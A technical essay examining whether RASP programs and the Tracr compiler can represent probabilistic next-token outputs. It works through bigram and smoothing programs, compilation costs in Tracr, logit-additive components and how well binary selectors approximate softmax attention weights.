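# Limits of RASP and Tracr-style transformer programs for probabilistic outputs

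## RASP, Tracr and what a language model outputs

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* so that people could describe a transformer's solution to a task in a few lines of code instead of matrices of weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) published *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it.

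Researchers use compiled transformers mainly to test methods for interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. They can check a proposed explanation of a compiled network against its source code, whereas the true algorithm of most trained networks is unknown. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses RASP to hard-code six transformers that each use a different procedure to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of one to ten. It then uses variants of these transformers to check a method for telling whether two networks share an algorithm.

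Permutation detection has one right answer for every input, as do the usual RASP exercises of sorting, reversing and bracket matching. Predicting the next word of a text usually has no single right answer, so a language model outputs a probability for every word that could come next. It is unclear how much of that behaviour a RASP program can describe.

### From a prefix to a probability distribution

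A language model takes as input a prefix, which is the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. A decoder-only transformer, the usual type for generating text, turns each token and its position into a vector of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the existing vector, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into one real number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

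Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into the next-token distribution. If z(y) is the logit of token y, its probability is

q(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Take a sentence that interpretability researchers have studied closely: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three continuations are possible and that their logits are 2 for "Mary", 1 for "the" and 0 for "John". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now let one attention head add 1 to the logit of "Mary". Her name rises to 0.84 and the other two fall to 0.11 and 0.04. The head has moved probability towards one token and left the others possible. With finite logits this is always so, since softmax never gives a token a probability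 of exactly 0 or 1.

Softmax also appears inside every attention head. The head computes a score for each pair of positions, and for each position softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head's output at that position is the weighted average of the values at the positions it can read. These weights are distributed over positions in the text, while the output softmax distributes probability over words in the vocabulary, so a programming language could represent one of them well and the other badly.

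To score a predicted distribution q against the token y that actually came next, the standard measure is log loss, −ln q(y). In the example before the extra head, the loss is 0.41 if the next word is "Mary" and 2.41 if it is "John". When several continuations are possible and p gives their true probabilities, the expected log loss splits into two parts:

expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q), with KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln (p(y) / q(y)).

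The entropy H(p) is loss that no predictor can avoid. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p, and it is zero only when q equals p.

A two-token case shows why this measure differs from counting correct answers. Suppose the next token is "x" with probability 0.7 and "a" with probability 0.3. A predictor that gives each token 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.08. A predictor that gives "x" 0.99 always ranks the likelier token first, but its KL divergence is 0.78, more than nine times as high. A predictor that gives "x" probability 1 has an infinite divergence, because it gives "a" probability 0 even though "a" can occur. If we read the output of a program that returns only one token as a probability of 1, its divergence is also infinite whenever the next token is uncertain.

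### The primitives of RASP

A RASP program given an input of length n works only with sequences of length n and n-by-n matrices. A variable that holds one value for each position is called an s-op, short for sequence operation. RASP has two built-in s-ops: `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions, counted from zero.

Elementwise operations compute a new s-op from existing ones, position by position. On the input "hello", the expression `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. Weiss and colleagues put almost no restriction on these operations, reasoning that a large enough MLP can approximate almost any function.

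Information moves between positions only through selectors and the aggregate operation. A selector is a matrix of true and false entries showing which positions each position reads from. The programmer builds it with `select`, using two s-ops (the keys and the queries) and a yes-or-no comparison between their values. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the comparison "less than", the first row has only the first position marked true, the second row has the first two, and the third row has all three. `aggregate` averages the values of another s-op over the marked positions in each row. With this selector and the values [10, 20, 30], the result is [10, 15, 20]. If a row has no marked positions, `aggregate` returns a default value such as 0 for that row.

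RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The convenience function `selector_width` counts the marked positions in each row, and Weiss and colleagues build it from the operations above.

The running example in Lindner and colleagues is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
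prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is elementwise. The second builds a selector in which each position marks itself and everything before it. The third takes the average of the ones and zeros in `is_x` over those positions. On the input "x a c x" the values are:

| | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | 4th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | x | a | c | x |
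| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| positions in the average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

`frac_prevs` returns fractions even though every selector entry is true or false, because it averages ones and zeros. One could read the last value as a crude forecast that the next token will be "x" with probability 1/2, since half of the tokens so far were "x". With "a" or "c" in place of "x", the program returns 1/4 for each at the last position, so the three fractions sum to one. The program wasn't written as a language model and would be a very bad one, but it shows that RASP values don't have to be all-or-nothing.

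Most RASP programs use such fractions only as intermediate values in computing a definite answer. For example, Weiss and colleagues' program for checking balanced brackets subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones, tests whether the difference ever falls below zero, and outputs true or false.

### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Tracr first traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation. The vocabulary and maximum input length are finite and the program is deterministic, so each s-op can take only finitely many values, and the compiler computes a list that contains all of them. It stores a categorical variable as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for the current value and 0 elsewhere, and a numerical variable as the size of a single dimension. Each elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table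 for categorical variables and as a piecewise linear approximation for numerical ones. Each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. The selector determines the matrix that scores pairs of positions, scaled up so that softmax is almost uniform over the selected ones, and the aggregate determines the matrix that carries the values across. A heuristic then assigns these blocks to alternating attention and MLP layers, each s-op gets its own dimensions of the residual stream for the whole depth of the network, and the compiler writes out the weight matrices. Every input must begin with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which provides a harmless position for a head's attention weight when its selector marks nothing, since softmax weights always sum to one. The compiled network has no layer normalisation, the rescaling step that ordinary transformers apply to their vectors.

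Compiled this way, `frac_prevs` has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, with twelve for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`. The network uses one MLP and one attention head, then reads its output from the `frac_prevs` dimension as a single number between 0 and 1 at each position. It produces no logits over the vocabulary and applies softmax only inside its attention head.

Tracr also supports only part of RASP. RASP lets a programmer join two selectors with "and" or "or", but Tracr does not, because a single attention head has no natural counterpart for this operation. The programmer must instead rewrite the program with combined variables. Lindner and colleagues still compiled a program for every task in the original RASP paper.

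### Dialects for learning and for proofs

Later authors have cut RASP down or extended it, and results about one dialect do not automatically hold for another.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduces RASP-L, which is limited to operations that should be easy for a transformer to learn. Variables are small bounded integers, positions can only be compared or changed by one, and aggregation can take a minimum or maximum as well as a mean. Programs read only leftwards, and the last value they output is the next token. The paper always uses greedy decoding because its tasks are deterministic.

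Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) defined B-RASP in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. Its variables can only be true or false, and its attention reads a single position, the leftmost or rightmost one that meets a condition. The paper uses B-RASP to prove that transformers with this kind of hard attention and no position embeddings recognise exactly the star-free languages, a class of string patterns that excludes, for example, "an even number of a's and nothing else".

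*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced C-RASP, which also lets a program count the earlier positions where a condition holds, add such counts and compare them. When a program is used to recognise a language, its last operation must still return true or false.

Papers differ on which version of C-RASP matches fixed-precision transformers. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that these transformers recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP defines. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a proof that they match C-RASP₊, a fragment restricted to positive coefficients. The two statements may differ because they assume that the network rounds its numbers at different points. Both equivalences concern which strings a network accepts, and a network can accept the right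 strings without giving the right probabilities. By contrast, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses a dialect called D-RASP, which keeps softmax attention and outputs next-token logits.

### The charge against RASP and Tracr

Lindner and colleagues, who built Tracr, write in an appendix on limitations that RASP is meant for algorithmic tasks that map an input sequence to a discrete output sequence, whereas language models map a sequence to a probability distribution over the next token. They add that circuits in real models often consist of components that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens based on earlier ones, like the invented head that added 1 to the logit of "Mary". RASP, and therefore Tracr, "cannot model such 'probabilistic' computation", though they think an extension of RASP could.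 Separately, they note that RASP has only binary attention patterns, which limits the algorithms it can implement, and they point to a possible extension with numeric patterns that Weiss and colleagues had already discussed.

Two years earlier, Weiss and colleagues had conceded that they did not expect any researcher to write a strong language model or translation system in RASP, because nobody can write one by hand in any programming language. The obstacle is the size of the program a person would have to write, so it would remain even if RASP had logits, softmax attention and every other probabilistic feature. Sun and Toneva (2026) similarly call it difficult to write a symbolic algorithm that predicts the next token from end to end.

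The complaint that RASP "cannot do probabilities" can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which. The language may be unable to express the computation, or may need an impractically long program to do so. The compiler may not support something the language allows, as with Tracr and joined selectors. Or the scoring may ignore probabilities. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to sort, supervised its attention patterns to match a RASP program, and reported 99.0% accuracy, counting a position as correct if the right token had the highest probability. The network output a full distribution at every position, but a probability of 0.51 for the right token scored the same as 0.99.

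The criticism also covers several separate subjects, including outputs and attention weights. For outputs, the question is whether a program can return a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and whether its parts can raise and lower those probabilities as real components do. `frac_prevs` suggests that the primitives can do more here than the appendix acknowledges, at least for simple statistics of the text. For attention weights, a binary selector can divide attention equally among two or three positions, but it cannot directly give one position 0.7 and another 0.3. How much this limits a program, and how many extra steps it needs to compensate, are open questions.

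The appendix does not cover uncertainty. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. Softmax does not guarantee calibration. A program could use real-valued attention and output a proper distribution over tokens, yet still assign a probability of 0.9 to continuations that occur 60% of the time.

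## One answer, a set of allowed tokens, or a full distribution

Lindner and colleagues contrast a discrete output with a probability distribution over the next token. Experiments on formal languages often use an intermediate output, the set of tokens that could come next. A program can do nearly the same computation for all three outputs, which differ mainly in how much of the result they keep.

### What each output leaves out

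Suppose that after some prefix the next token is "x" with probability 0.6 and "y" with probability 0.4. A program that returns only the most likely token returns "x". It would also return "x" if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, or 0.99 and 0.01. A score that checks only the top token therefore gives the same mark to a predictor that outputs (0.6, 0.4), which is exactly right, and to one that outputs (0.99, 0.01). The KL divergence is zero for the correct predictor. For the overconfident one it is

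0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01) ≈ −0.30 + 1.48 = 1.18 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms. The damage comes from "y", which occurs 40% of the time although the predictor gives it one chance in a hundred. Underconfidence costs much less here: the prediction (0.51, 0.49) has a divergence of only 0.02. A one-hot output, which gives "x" probability 1, again has an infinite expected log loss.

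A program that returns the set of allowed tokens would output {x, y}. This set shows that "y" is possible, but it is the same for probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.99, 0.01). Computing a log loss for a set requires an added assumption, for example that all its members are equally likely. That assumption raises the expected loss by 0.02 nats if the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.4), and by 0.64 nats if they are (0.99, 0.01). The loss stays finite as long as the set contains every token that can occur.

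Researchers who train networks on formal languages often use the symbol-prediction task, which asks for such sets. After each prefix of a string, the network marks every symbol that could come next in some complete string of the language, including an end marker if the string could stop there. In a typical setup, the network has a separate yes-or-no output for each symbol, and a string counts as correct only if the whole set is right after every prefix. For balanced brackets, the prefix "[[]" allows "[" and "]" but not the end marker, since one bracket is still open. The empty prefix allows "[" and the end marker.

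A RASP dialect can easily produce sets of allowed tokens. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) gives a C-RASP program for balanced brackets that works much like the RASP one but uses counts instead of fractions. Its counts of opening and closing brackets are also enough for symbol prediction. If the prefix has no violation, "[" is always allowed, "]" is allowed if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end marker is allowed if the counts are equal. To predict symbols, the program needs three Boolean outputs instead of one.

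The set of allowed next tokens doesn't determine their probabilities. One source of bracket strings might close an open bracket with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, yet the correct sets would be the same for both. A network can therefore be perfect at symbol prediction and still be a bad language model for either source.

### Probabilities from a deterministic program

A RASP program contains no random numbers, but it doesn't need them to output probabilities. It would only have to compute the distribution, because drawing a token from it is a separate step. A trained transformer also computes the same logits whenever it receives the same prefix, and other software then samples a token at random.

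The simplest case is a bigram model, a language model whose predictions depend only on the current token. With the vocabulary {a, b, c}, the probability of "b" could be

```
p_b = 0.7 if tokens == "a" else 0.2
```

with similar lines for `p_a` and `p_c`. These lines are elementwise, so they need no selector, and Tracr could compile each one as a lookup table. A program of this kind can hold the probabilities of any bigram model, and theorists have proved exact results for transformers and longer n-grams too. The problem is size. The table needs one number for every pair of tokens, which is nine numbers here and 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000.

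A more interesting program estimates bigram probabilities from the prefix itself:

```
prev_token = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
after_same = select(prev_token, tokens, ==)
p_a = aggregate(after_same, indicator(tokens == "a"))
p_b = aggregate(after_same, indicator(tokens == "b"))
p_c = aggregate(after_same, indicator(tokens == "c"))
```

The first line gives every position the token to its left. This works for letters because the selector marks only one position, so RASP passes the value on without averaging it, as Weiss and colleagues explain. The first position has nothing to its left and receives a default value that is not one of the letters. In the second line, each position marks every position whose previous token matches its own current token, which finds the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. Heads in trained transformers that attend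 in roughly this way are called induction heads. The last three lines compute how often each vocabulary item appears among these successors, using `indicator` to turn true and false into 1 and 0.

In the input "a b a c a b a", the last token is "a", and the three earlier copies of "a" were followed by "b", "c" and "b". So at the last position the program returns 0 for "a", 2/3 for "b" and 1/3 for "c", which is a proper distribution. Unlike `frac_prevs`, which averages over all the tokens so far, this program averages only over those that followed earlier copies of the current token.

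The program has to run causally, so that each position reads only itself and earlier positions. Ordinary RASP lets every position read the whole input, so the first "a" would also return 2/3 and 1/3, based partly on the token it is supposed to predict. Lindner and colleagues added a causal mode that masks every selector, which prevents earlier positions from using later tokens in their predictions. The last position returns the same values in both modes.

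Elementwise steps can reduce these fractions to one answer or a set of allowed tokens. Choosing the token with the largest fraction gives "b", and keeping every token with a fraction above zero gives {b, c}. No program can recover 2/3 from either output alone.

### Smoothing needs counts as well as fractions

The raw fractions make bad forecasts early in a text. At the third token of the example, the only earlier "a" was followed by "b", so the program gives "b" a probability of 1. The next token is "c", so the log loss is infinite. At the first, second and fourth tokens, the current token has not appeared before, so the program returns 0 for all three letters, which is not a probability distribution.

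Add-one smoothing solves both problems by counting every token in the vocabulary one extra time. If the selector marks n positions and a token's fraction is f, its smoothed probability in a three-token vocabulary is (nf + 1)/(n + 3). At the end of the example, n is 3, so "a" gets 1/6, "b" gets 1/2 and "c" gets 1/3.

The formula needs n because a fraction does not show how much evidence is behind it. A fraction of 2/3 from three observations becomes 1/2 after smoothing, while 2/3 from 300 observations becomes 0.66. RASP can supply the count with `selector_width`:

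```
n = selector_width(after_same)
smooth_b = (n * p_b + 1) / (n + 3)
```

On the whole example the two versions of the program give:

| Position | Token | Successors of earlier copies | Fractions for a, b, c | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | b | none | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | a | b | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 4 | c | none | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
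| 5 | a | b, c | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 |
| 6 | b | a | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 7 | a | b, c, b | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

The next token is known for each of the first six rows. The smoothed program gives those six tokens probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 2/5 and 1/2, for an average log loss of 1.05 nats, compared with 1.10 for uniform guessing. The gain is tiny, as expected with only seven tokens, but the loss is finite and the program is a working language model.

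RASP programs can output next-token probabilities for statistics that a person knows how to write down, so the claim that RASP cannot model "probabilistic" computation is too strong if it means that they cannot. However, RASP formally builds towards a single final s-op, with lists and dictionaries as a convenience, so the distribution is a family of s-ops that share most of their code. This makes little difference for a vocabulary of three tokens but is a serious burden for a vocabulary of 50,000.

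### What the program costs in Tracr

Compiling the program is harder than writing it. A numerical variable holds a single number, so a distribution needs one numerical s-op for every vocabulary item. Each of the three `aggregate` lines becomes its own attention head, even though all three heads have the same attention pattern.

An ordinary transformer would need only one head, because averaging one-hot vectors over several positions gives the whole distribution. If "a", "b" and "c" have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average for "b", "c" and "b" is (0, 2/3, 1/3). Tracr does not allow this operation. Lindner and colleagues let a head carry categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token, and their usage guide lists taking a mean as an operation that requires numerical variables.

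The restriction protects the meaning of the source program. In RASP, the average of the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, but the average of their one-hot vectors has 1/4 in each entry, which is not the code for 2.5. The compiler cannot determine in advance how many positions a selector will mark, so it accepts the line `aggregate(after_same, tokens)`. A separate check can report the problem, but only for a particular input. If someone compiled that line, the construction implies that the network would hold the distribution (0, 2/3, 1/3) in its residual stream at the last position. Because the variable is categorical, the output step would then return only the token with the largest entry, "b", and discard the distribution.

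The compiler also accepts only one output s-op per program. A user could compile the bigram program three times, once for each letter, or compile a program whose final s-op depends on all three fractions and read them from the intermediate activations, which Lindner and colleagues make available for inspection. A user could also pack all three counts into a single categorical variable with one label for every combination. For inputs of up to seven tokens, the compiler treats each count as ranging from 0 to 7, which makes 512 labels. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, there would be more than 10^45 labels.

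Tracr also requires a selector's keys and queries to be categorical. This doesn't restrict the bigram program, which compares only positions and tokens, both already categorical. But a program that selects positions by a computed probability, such as all positions where `p_b` is above one half, would first need an MLP to convert that probability into a category.

When a selector marks nothing, the compiled head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token and returns zero. By default, Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100 and gives this token half the score of a match. If anything matches, the token's weight relative to each matching position is e^−50, or about 2 in 10^22, which is too small to disturb the fractions. If nothing matches, the token takes nearly all the weight and all three outputs are zero. The compiler accepts only 0 as the default for numerical variables, so the programmer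 cannot set it to 1/3. The programmer can instead count the matches with `selector_width`, map a count of zero to 1/3 and every other count to 0, and add the result to each fraction.

Tracr's code also limits numerical averages to zeros and ones, which suits the bigram program but would exclude, for example, averaging probabilities computed at earlier positions. The list of values that Tracr prepares for each variable also seems to be incomplete. Lindner and colleagues describe it as covering every value that can occur, but for averages of zeros and ones the code lists only 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which leaves out 2/3. This does no harm if the program outputs `p_b` directly, but a later elementwise step, such as taking a logarithm, could go wrong because Tracr builds such steps from the listed values.

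Add-one smoothing takes the most resources because its formula multiplies and divides two numerical variables, which Tracr can combine only linearly. The program can use categorical counts instead. To count how often "b" followed the current token, it has to select on both the previous token and the token itself. Tracr does not support joined selectors, so the programmer combines `prev_token` and `tokens` into a variable that holds pairs, and selects on that. For each vocabulary item, a lookup table then maps this count and the total n to a probability. The table has a hidden unit for every combination of the two counts, so it needs 64 units for inputs of up to seven tokens and about a million for inputs of up to 1,000. The resulting probability of 1/2 is a category label with its own dimension, as is every other possible fraction.

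Another kind of smoothing avoids this problem by mixing 90% of each fraction with 10% of a uniform distribution, which is a linear operation. At the end of the example, it gives 0.03 for "a", 0.63 for "b" and 0.33 for "c". It needs a count only to detect positions without matches, but it smooths the fractions by the same amount whether they come from three observations or 300.

Lindner and colleagues compress a compiled network into fewer dimensions by training it with cross-entropy for categorical outputs and mean squared error for numerical ones. A probability stored as a numerical variable would therefore be trained with mean squared error. Replacing a probability of 0.01 with 0 adds only 0.0001 to the squared error, but it makes the log loss infinite if that token ever occurs.

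### The same counts behind a yes-or-no answer

Programs that output a distribution are awkward to compile with Tracr. C-RASP cannot output one when researchers use it to recognise languages, because its output is then Boolean. Jiang and colleagues search for C-RASP programs automatically, using a method that repeatedly changes one rule and tends to keep changes that improve a score. The score penalises misclassified example strings heavily and program size lightly, and does not take probabilities into account.

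One of their benchmark languages, Next(Argmax), is nevertheless about bigram statistics. A string belongs to the language if each token after the first is the one that has most often followed the preceding token so far, with ties allowed. The string "a b a b a b" belongs, but the running example "a b a c a b a" does not, because its fourth token is "c" when only "b" has followed "a" up to that point.

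A program for this language needs the same transition counts as the bigram program, and C-RASP can compute them. Its counting operation also has a local version that counts only at positions a fixed distance back, which lets a program test the previous token. But the program returns only true or false for the string, not the values 2/3 and 1/3.

C-RASP has no division, but it can still test whether a fraction reaches a fixed threshold. The share of "b" is at least 0.6 exactly when five times the count of "b" is at least three times the total, and C-RASP can multiply by a fixed number through repeated addition. At the end of the running example, the count of "b" is 2 and the total is 3. The test for 0.6 succeeds because 5 × 2 is at least 3 × 3, and the test for 0.7 fails because 10 × 2 is less than 7 × 3. Nine such programs, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, would locate the probability to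 within a tenth. C-RASP's counting is therefore adequate for at least a coarse distribution, but a single program can't output one because it returns only one Boolean.

The program that Jiang and colleagues print for Next(Argmax) does not match their description of the language. It tests only whether "a" is the most frequent successor of "a", and it accepts a string if the test succeeds at any position. So it rejects "ab", which fits the description because all counts are tied at zero, and accepts "aab", which does not fit because the recorded successor of "a" is "a". This looks like an error in the listing. Their printed program for the majority language also reverses a comparison. They report 100% accuracy on training and held-out strings for Next(Argmax) after a search of 7.2 seconds. They also confirm some programs with a verification tool, but it compares a new program with a specification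 program, so it could not reveal a mistake in the specification.

### Evidence that adds up in logits

The appendix of Lindner and colleagues also raises a point that frequency counting does not address: some components raise or lower the probability of particular tokens. Their example is a circuit described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023). GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses it to complete sentences like the earlier one that ends "John gave the drink to". Some attention heads in the circuit raise the logit of "Mary", and others lower it.

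Such contributions add up in the logits. Adding v to the logit of one token multiplies its odds against every other token by e^v. Suppose the smoothed distribution from the bigram example gives 1/6 for "a", 1/2 for "b" and 1/3 for "c", and another component adds ln 2 to the logit of "c". This doubles the odds of "c", and after normalising, the probabilities are 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. The second component changes the most likely token from "b" to "c" without using the bigram counts.

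Adding logits differs from the averaging that `aggregate` does. Suppose two sources of evidence each give "x" a probability of 0.9 and "y" a probability of 0.1. Averaging the two distributions leaves these probabilities unchanged. Adding their logits raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, which gives "x" a probability of about 0.99. Adding logits is correct when the sources are independent and neither option is favoured to begin with. If both sources reflect the same evidence, adding their logits counts it twice and makes the model overconfident.

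RASP can represent this kind of computation if the program keeps a running score for every candidate. The following invented example has one rule that promotes a name that has occurred exactly once and another that suppresses any name that has already occurred:

```
n_mary = selector_width(select(tokens, "Mary", ==))
up_mary = 3 if n_mary == 1 else 0
down_mary = -1 if n_mary >= 1 else 0
logit_mary = up_mary + down_mary
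```

"John" has the same four lines, and "the" has a constant logit of 1. At the end of the sentence, "Mary" has occurred once and "John" twice. With only the promoting rule, the logits are 3 for "Mary", 1 for "the" and 0 for "John", and softmax gives "Mary" a probability of 0.84. With both rules, the logits are 2, 1 and −1, and its probability falls to 0.71. "Mary" is the most likely token either way, so omitting the suppressing rule would be penalized only if the program had to match the full distribution rather than return one token.

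RASP can express the final softmax, since its elementwise operations may include exponentials and division. In a compiled network, it would make more sense to output only the logits and apply the softmax outside the network, as ordinary language models do. Tracr could compile each logit separately, because adding two numerical variables is a linear operation.

In an ordinary transformer, the heads' contributions to a logit add up in the residual stream without any further step. Tracr instead gives every s-op its own dimensions, so `up_mary` and `down_mary` stay separate until an extra operation writes their sum into a third dimension. With a vocabulary of 50,000, storing two contributions and a sum for every token would take 150,000 dimensions, and each additional head that affects every token would add another 50,000. A more efficient compiler could let s-ops share dimensions.

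The invented rules are far simpler than anything in GPT-2, and even the published account of the circuit needs some caution. Lindner and colleagues note that circuits in trained models take a lot of work to identify, and that descriptions of them can be incomplete or wrong even after careful analysis. They cite the original account of induction heads, which later researchers had to modify before it adequately explained the behaviour of even small attention-only models. The argument about RASP depends only on the claim that separate components raise and lower the same logit, which a program with numerical scores can also do.

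## Binary selectors and weighted attention averages

The heads that raise or lower the logit of "Mary" combine information from earlier positions, and softmax lets them weight each position differently. If a RASP selector marks k positions, `aggregate` gives each of them a weight of 1/k and the others 0.

### One selector against one softmax head

Suppose a head gives three positions scores of 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax weights are about 0.09, 0.245 and 0.665. A single selector can produce only seven sets of weights, one for each non-empty set of positions. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights, measures how far each of the seven is from the softmax weights. It equals the largest possible gap between the two weighted averages when all values lie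 between 0 and 1.

| Marked positions | Weights | Distance from softmax |
|---|---|---|
| second, third | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.255 |
| all | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.332 |
| third | 0, 0, 1 | 0.335 |
| first, third | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.410 |
| first, second | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.665 |
| second | 0, 1, 0 | 0.755 |
| first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.910 |

The best selector marks the last two positions, but its weights are still 0.255 away from the softmax weights. For the values 0, 1 and 0, the softmax average is 0.245 and the selector's average is 0.5, so they differ by the full 0.255.

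The best selector can depend on how the error is measured. Suppose the three positions hold three different tokens and the program uses the weights as next-token probabilities, as the bigram program does. Marking only the last two positions gives the first token a probability of 0, while the softmax head gives it 0.09, so the KL divergence is infinite. Only marking all three positions gives a finite divergence, which is 0.27 nats. If a later step uses only the token with the largest share, marking the third position alone is enough.

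### One selector for each score

A program with several selectors can reproduce the softmax average exactly, provided that the scores take a limited number of values. Write s for a position's score and v for its value. The softmax average is

Σ exp(s) v / Σ exp(s),

where both sums run over positions. Positions with the same score have the same weight, so they can share a term. If n(s) positions have score s and the mean of their values is m(s), the average becomes

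Σ exp(s) n(s) m(s) / Σ exp(s) n(s),

where the sums now run over the different scores. RASP can compute every part of this. A selector marks the positions with a given score, `aggregate` returns their mean, `selector_width` returns their number, and exp(s) is a constant. If an s-op called `score` holds 0, 1 or 2 at each position, the program is:

```
at_0 = select(score, 0, ==)
at_1 = select(score, 1, ==)
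at_2 = select(score, 2, ==)
w_0 = selector_width(at_0)
w_1 = exp(1) * selector_width(at_1)
w_2 = exp(2) * selector_width(at_2)
total = (w_0 * aggregate(at_0, v)
       + w_1 * aggregate(at_1, v)
       + w_2 * aggregate(at_2, v))
soft = total / (w_0 + w_1 + w_2)
```

In an example with five positions, the scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and the values are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The mean value is 1/2 for the two positions with score 0, 1 for the two with score 1, and 0 for the last position. The numerator is 1 × 2 × 1/2 + 2.72 × 2 × 1 + 7.39 × 1 × 0 = 6.44, and the denominator is 2 + 5.44 + 7.39 = 14.83. The result is 0.43, the same as softmax gives directly, while an equal average over all five positions would be 0.6.

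In most heads the score depends on the query as well as the key, so the selectors have to test both together, but the formula stays the same. Huang and colleagues use a similar reduction to counts when they prove that a restricted fragment of D-RASP is equivalent to C-RASP.

There is a shorter program if the score depends only on the position being read. It multiplies each value by exp(score) before averaging:

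```
soft = aggregate(all, exp(score) * v) / aggregate(all, exp(score))
```

Here `all` selects every position. The program needs only this one selector, however many different scores there are. Weiss and colleagues point out that a compiler can merge aggregations into one head if they use the same selector in the same layer, so this version might need no more heads than the original. This method also works if the query variable has only a few possible values. The program computes one average for each query value, and each position then uses the average for its own value.

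For scores of this kind, the limits are therefore the program's size and how little it resembles the head it replaces. The general three-score version uses three aggregations and three counts to replace a single head. Tracr would also struggle with the program's last lines, because they multiply and divide numerical variables. Even if someone compiled the program by hand, none of its attention patterns would contain the weights 0.09, 0.245 and 0.665, so a researcher who used the compiled network to test a method that reads attention patterns would be testing it on a different mechanism from the original head's.

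Attention patterns in trained transformers can differ from RASP selectors even on tasks that suit RASP. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes their programs called for on eight tasks, and the best network for each task was 96% to 100% accurate. They report a full match between the learned and programmed attention patterns for only one task, counting tokens with a beginning-of-sequence token. For reversing a sequence, one learned head matched its selector, but another favoured the last position, while the program averages over the whole input. A mismatch can also mean that the network found a different algorithm, so these results do not show how often trained heads need unequal weights. When Weiss and colleagues also supervised the attention patterns, as in their sorting experiment, the networks learned patterns similar to the programmed ones.

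### Scores with too many values

If a head scores positions by their tokens, it may give every key token a different score for the same query token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the program would then need up to 50,000 selectors to replace that one head.

Scores that depend on position are harder to handle, because the number of possible scores can grow with the length of the text. A RASP program has a fixed number of selectors, so it cannot have one for every distance in texts of unlimited length. Some of these scores can still be simplified. For example, if position i scores each earlier position j as j − i, so that nearer positions count for more, the term −i is the same for every j and cancels in the softmax. The remaining score depends only on j, so the short program works, at least in exact arithmetic. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, exp(j) overflows at around position 710. A score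 that contains the product of i and j does not simplify in this way.

Averages from earlier layers also lead to many possible attention scores. In a text of 100 tokens, `frac_prevs` can take 3,045 different values. A later head that multiplied the fraction at one position by the fraction at another would have even more possible scores.

Rounding helps if the scores stay within a fixed range. If rounding moves each score by at most δ, the log-odds of any group of positions change by at most 2δ. A probability changes at most a quarter as fast as its log-odds, so the total variation distance is at most δ/2. For scores between 0 and 1, rounding to the nearest tenth needs only eleven selectors, however long the text is, and keeps this distance to at most 0.025. If the range of the scores grows with the text, the number of selectors grows too.

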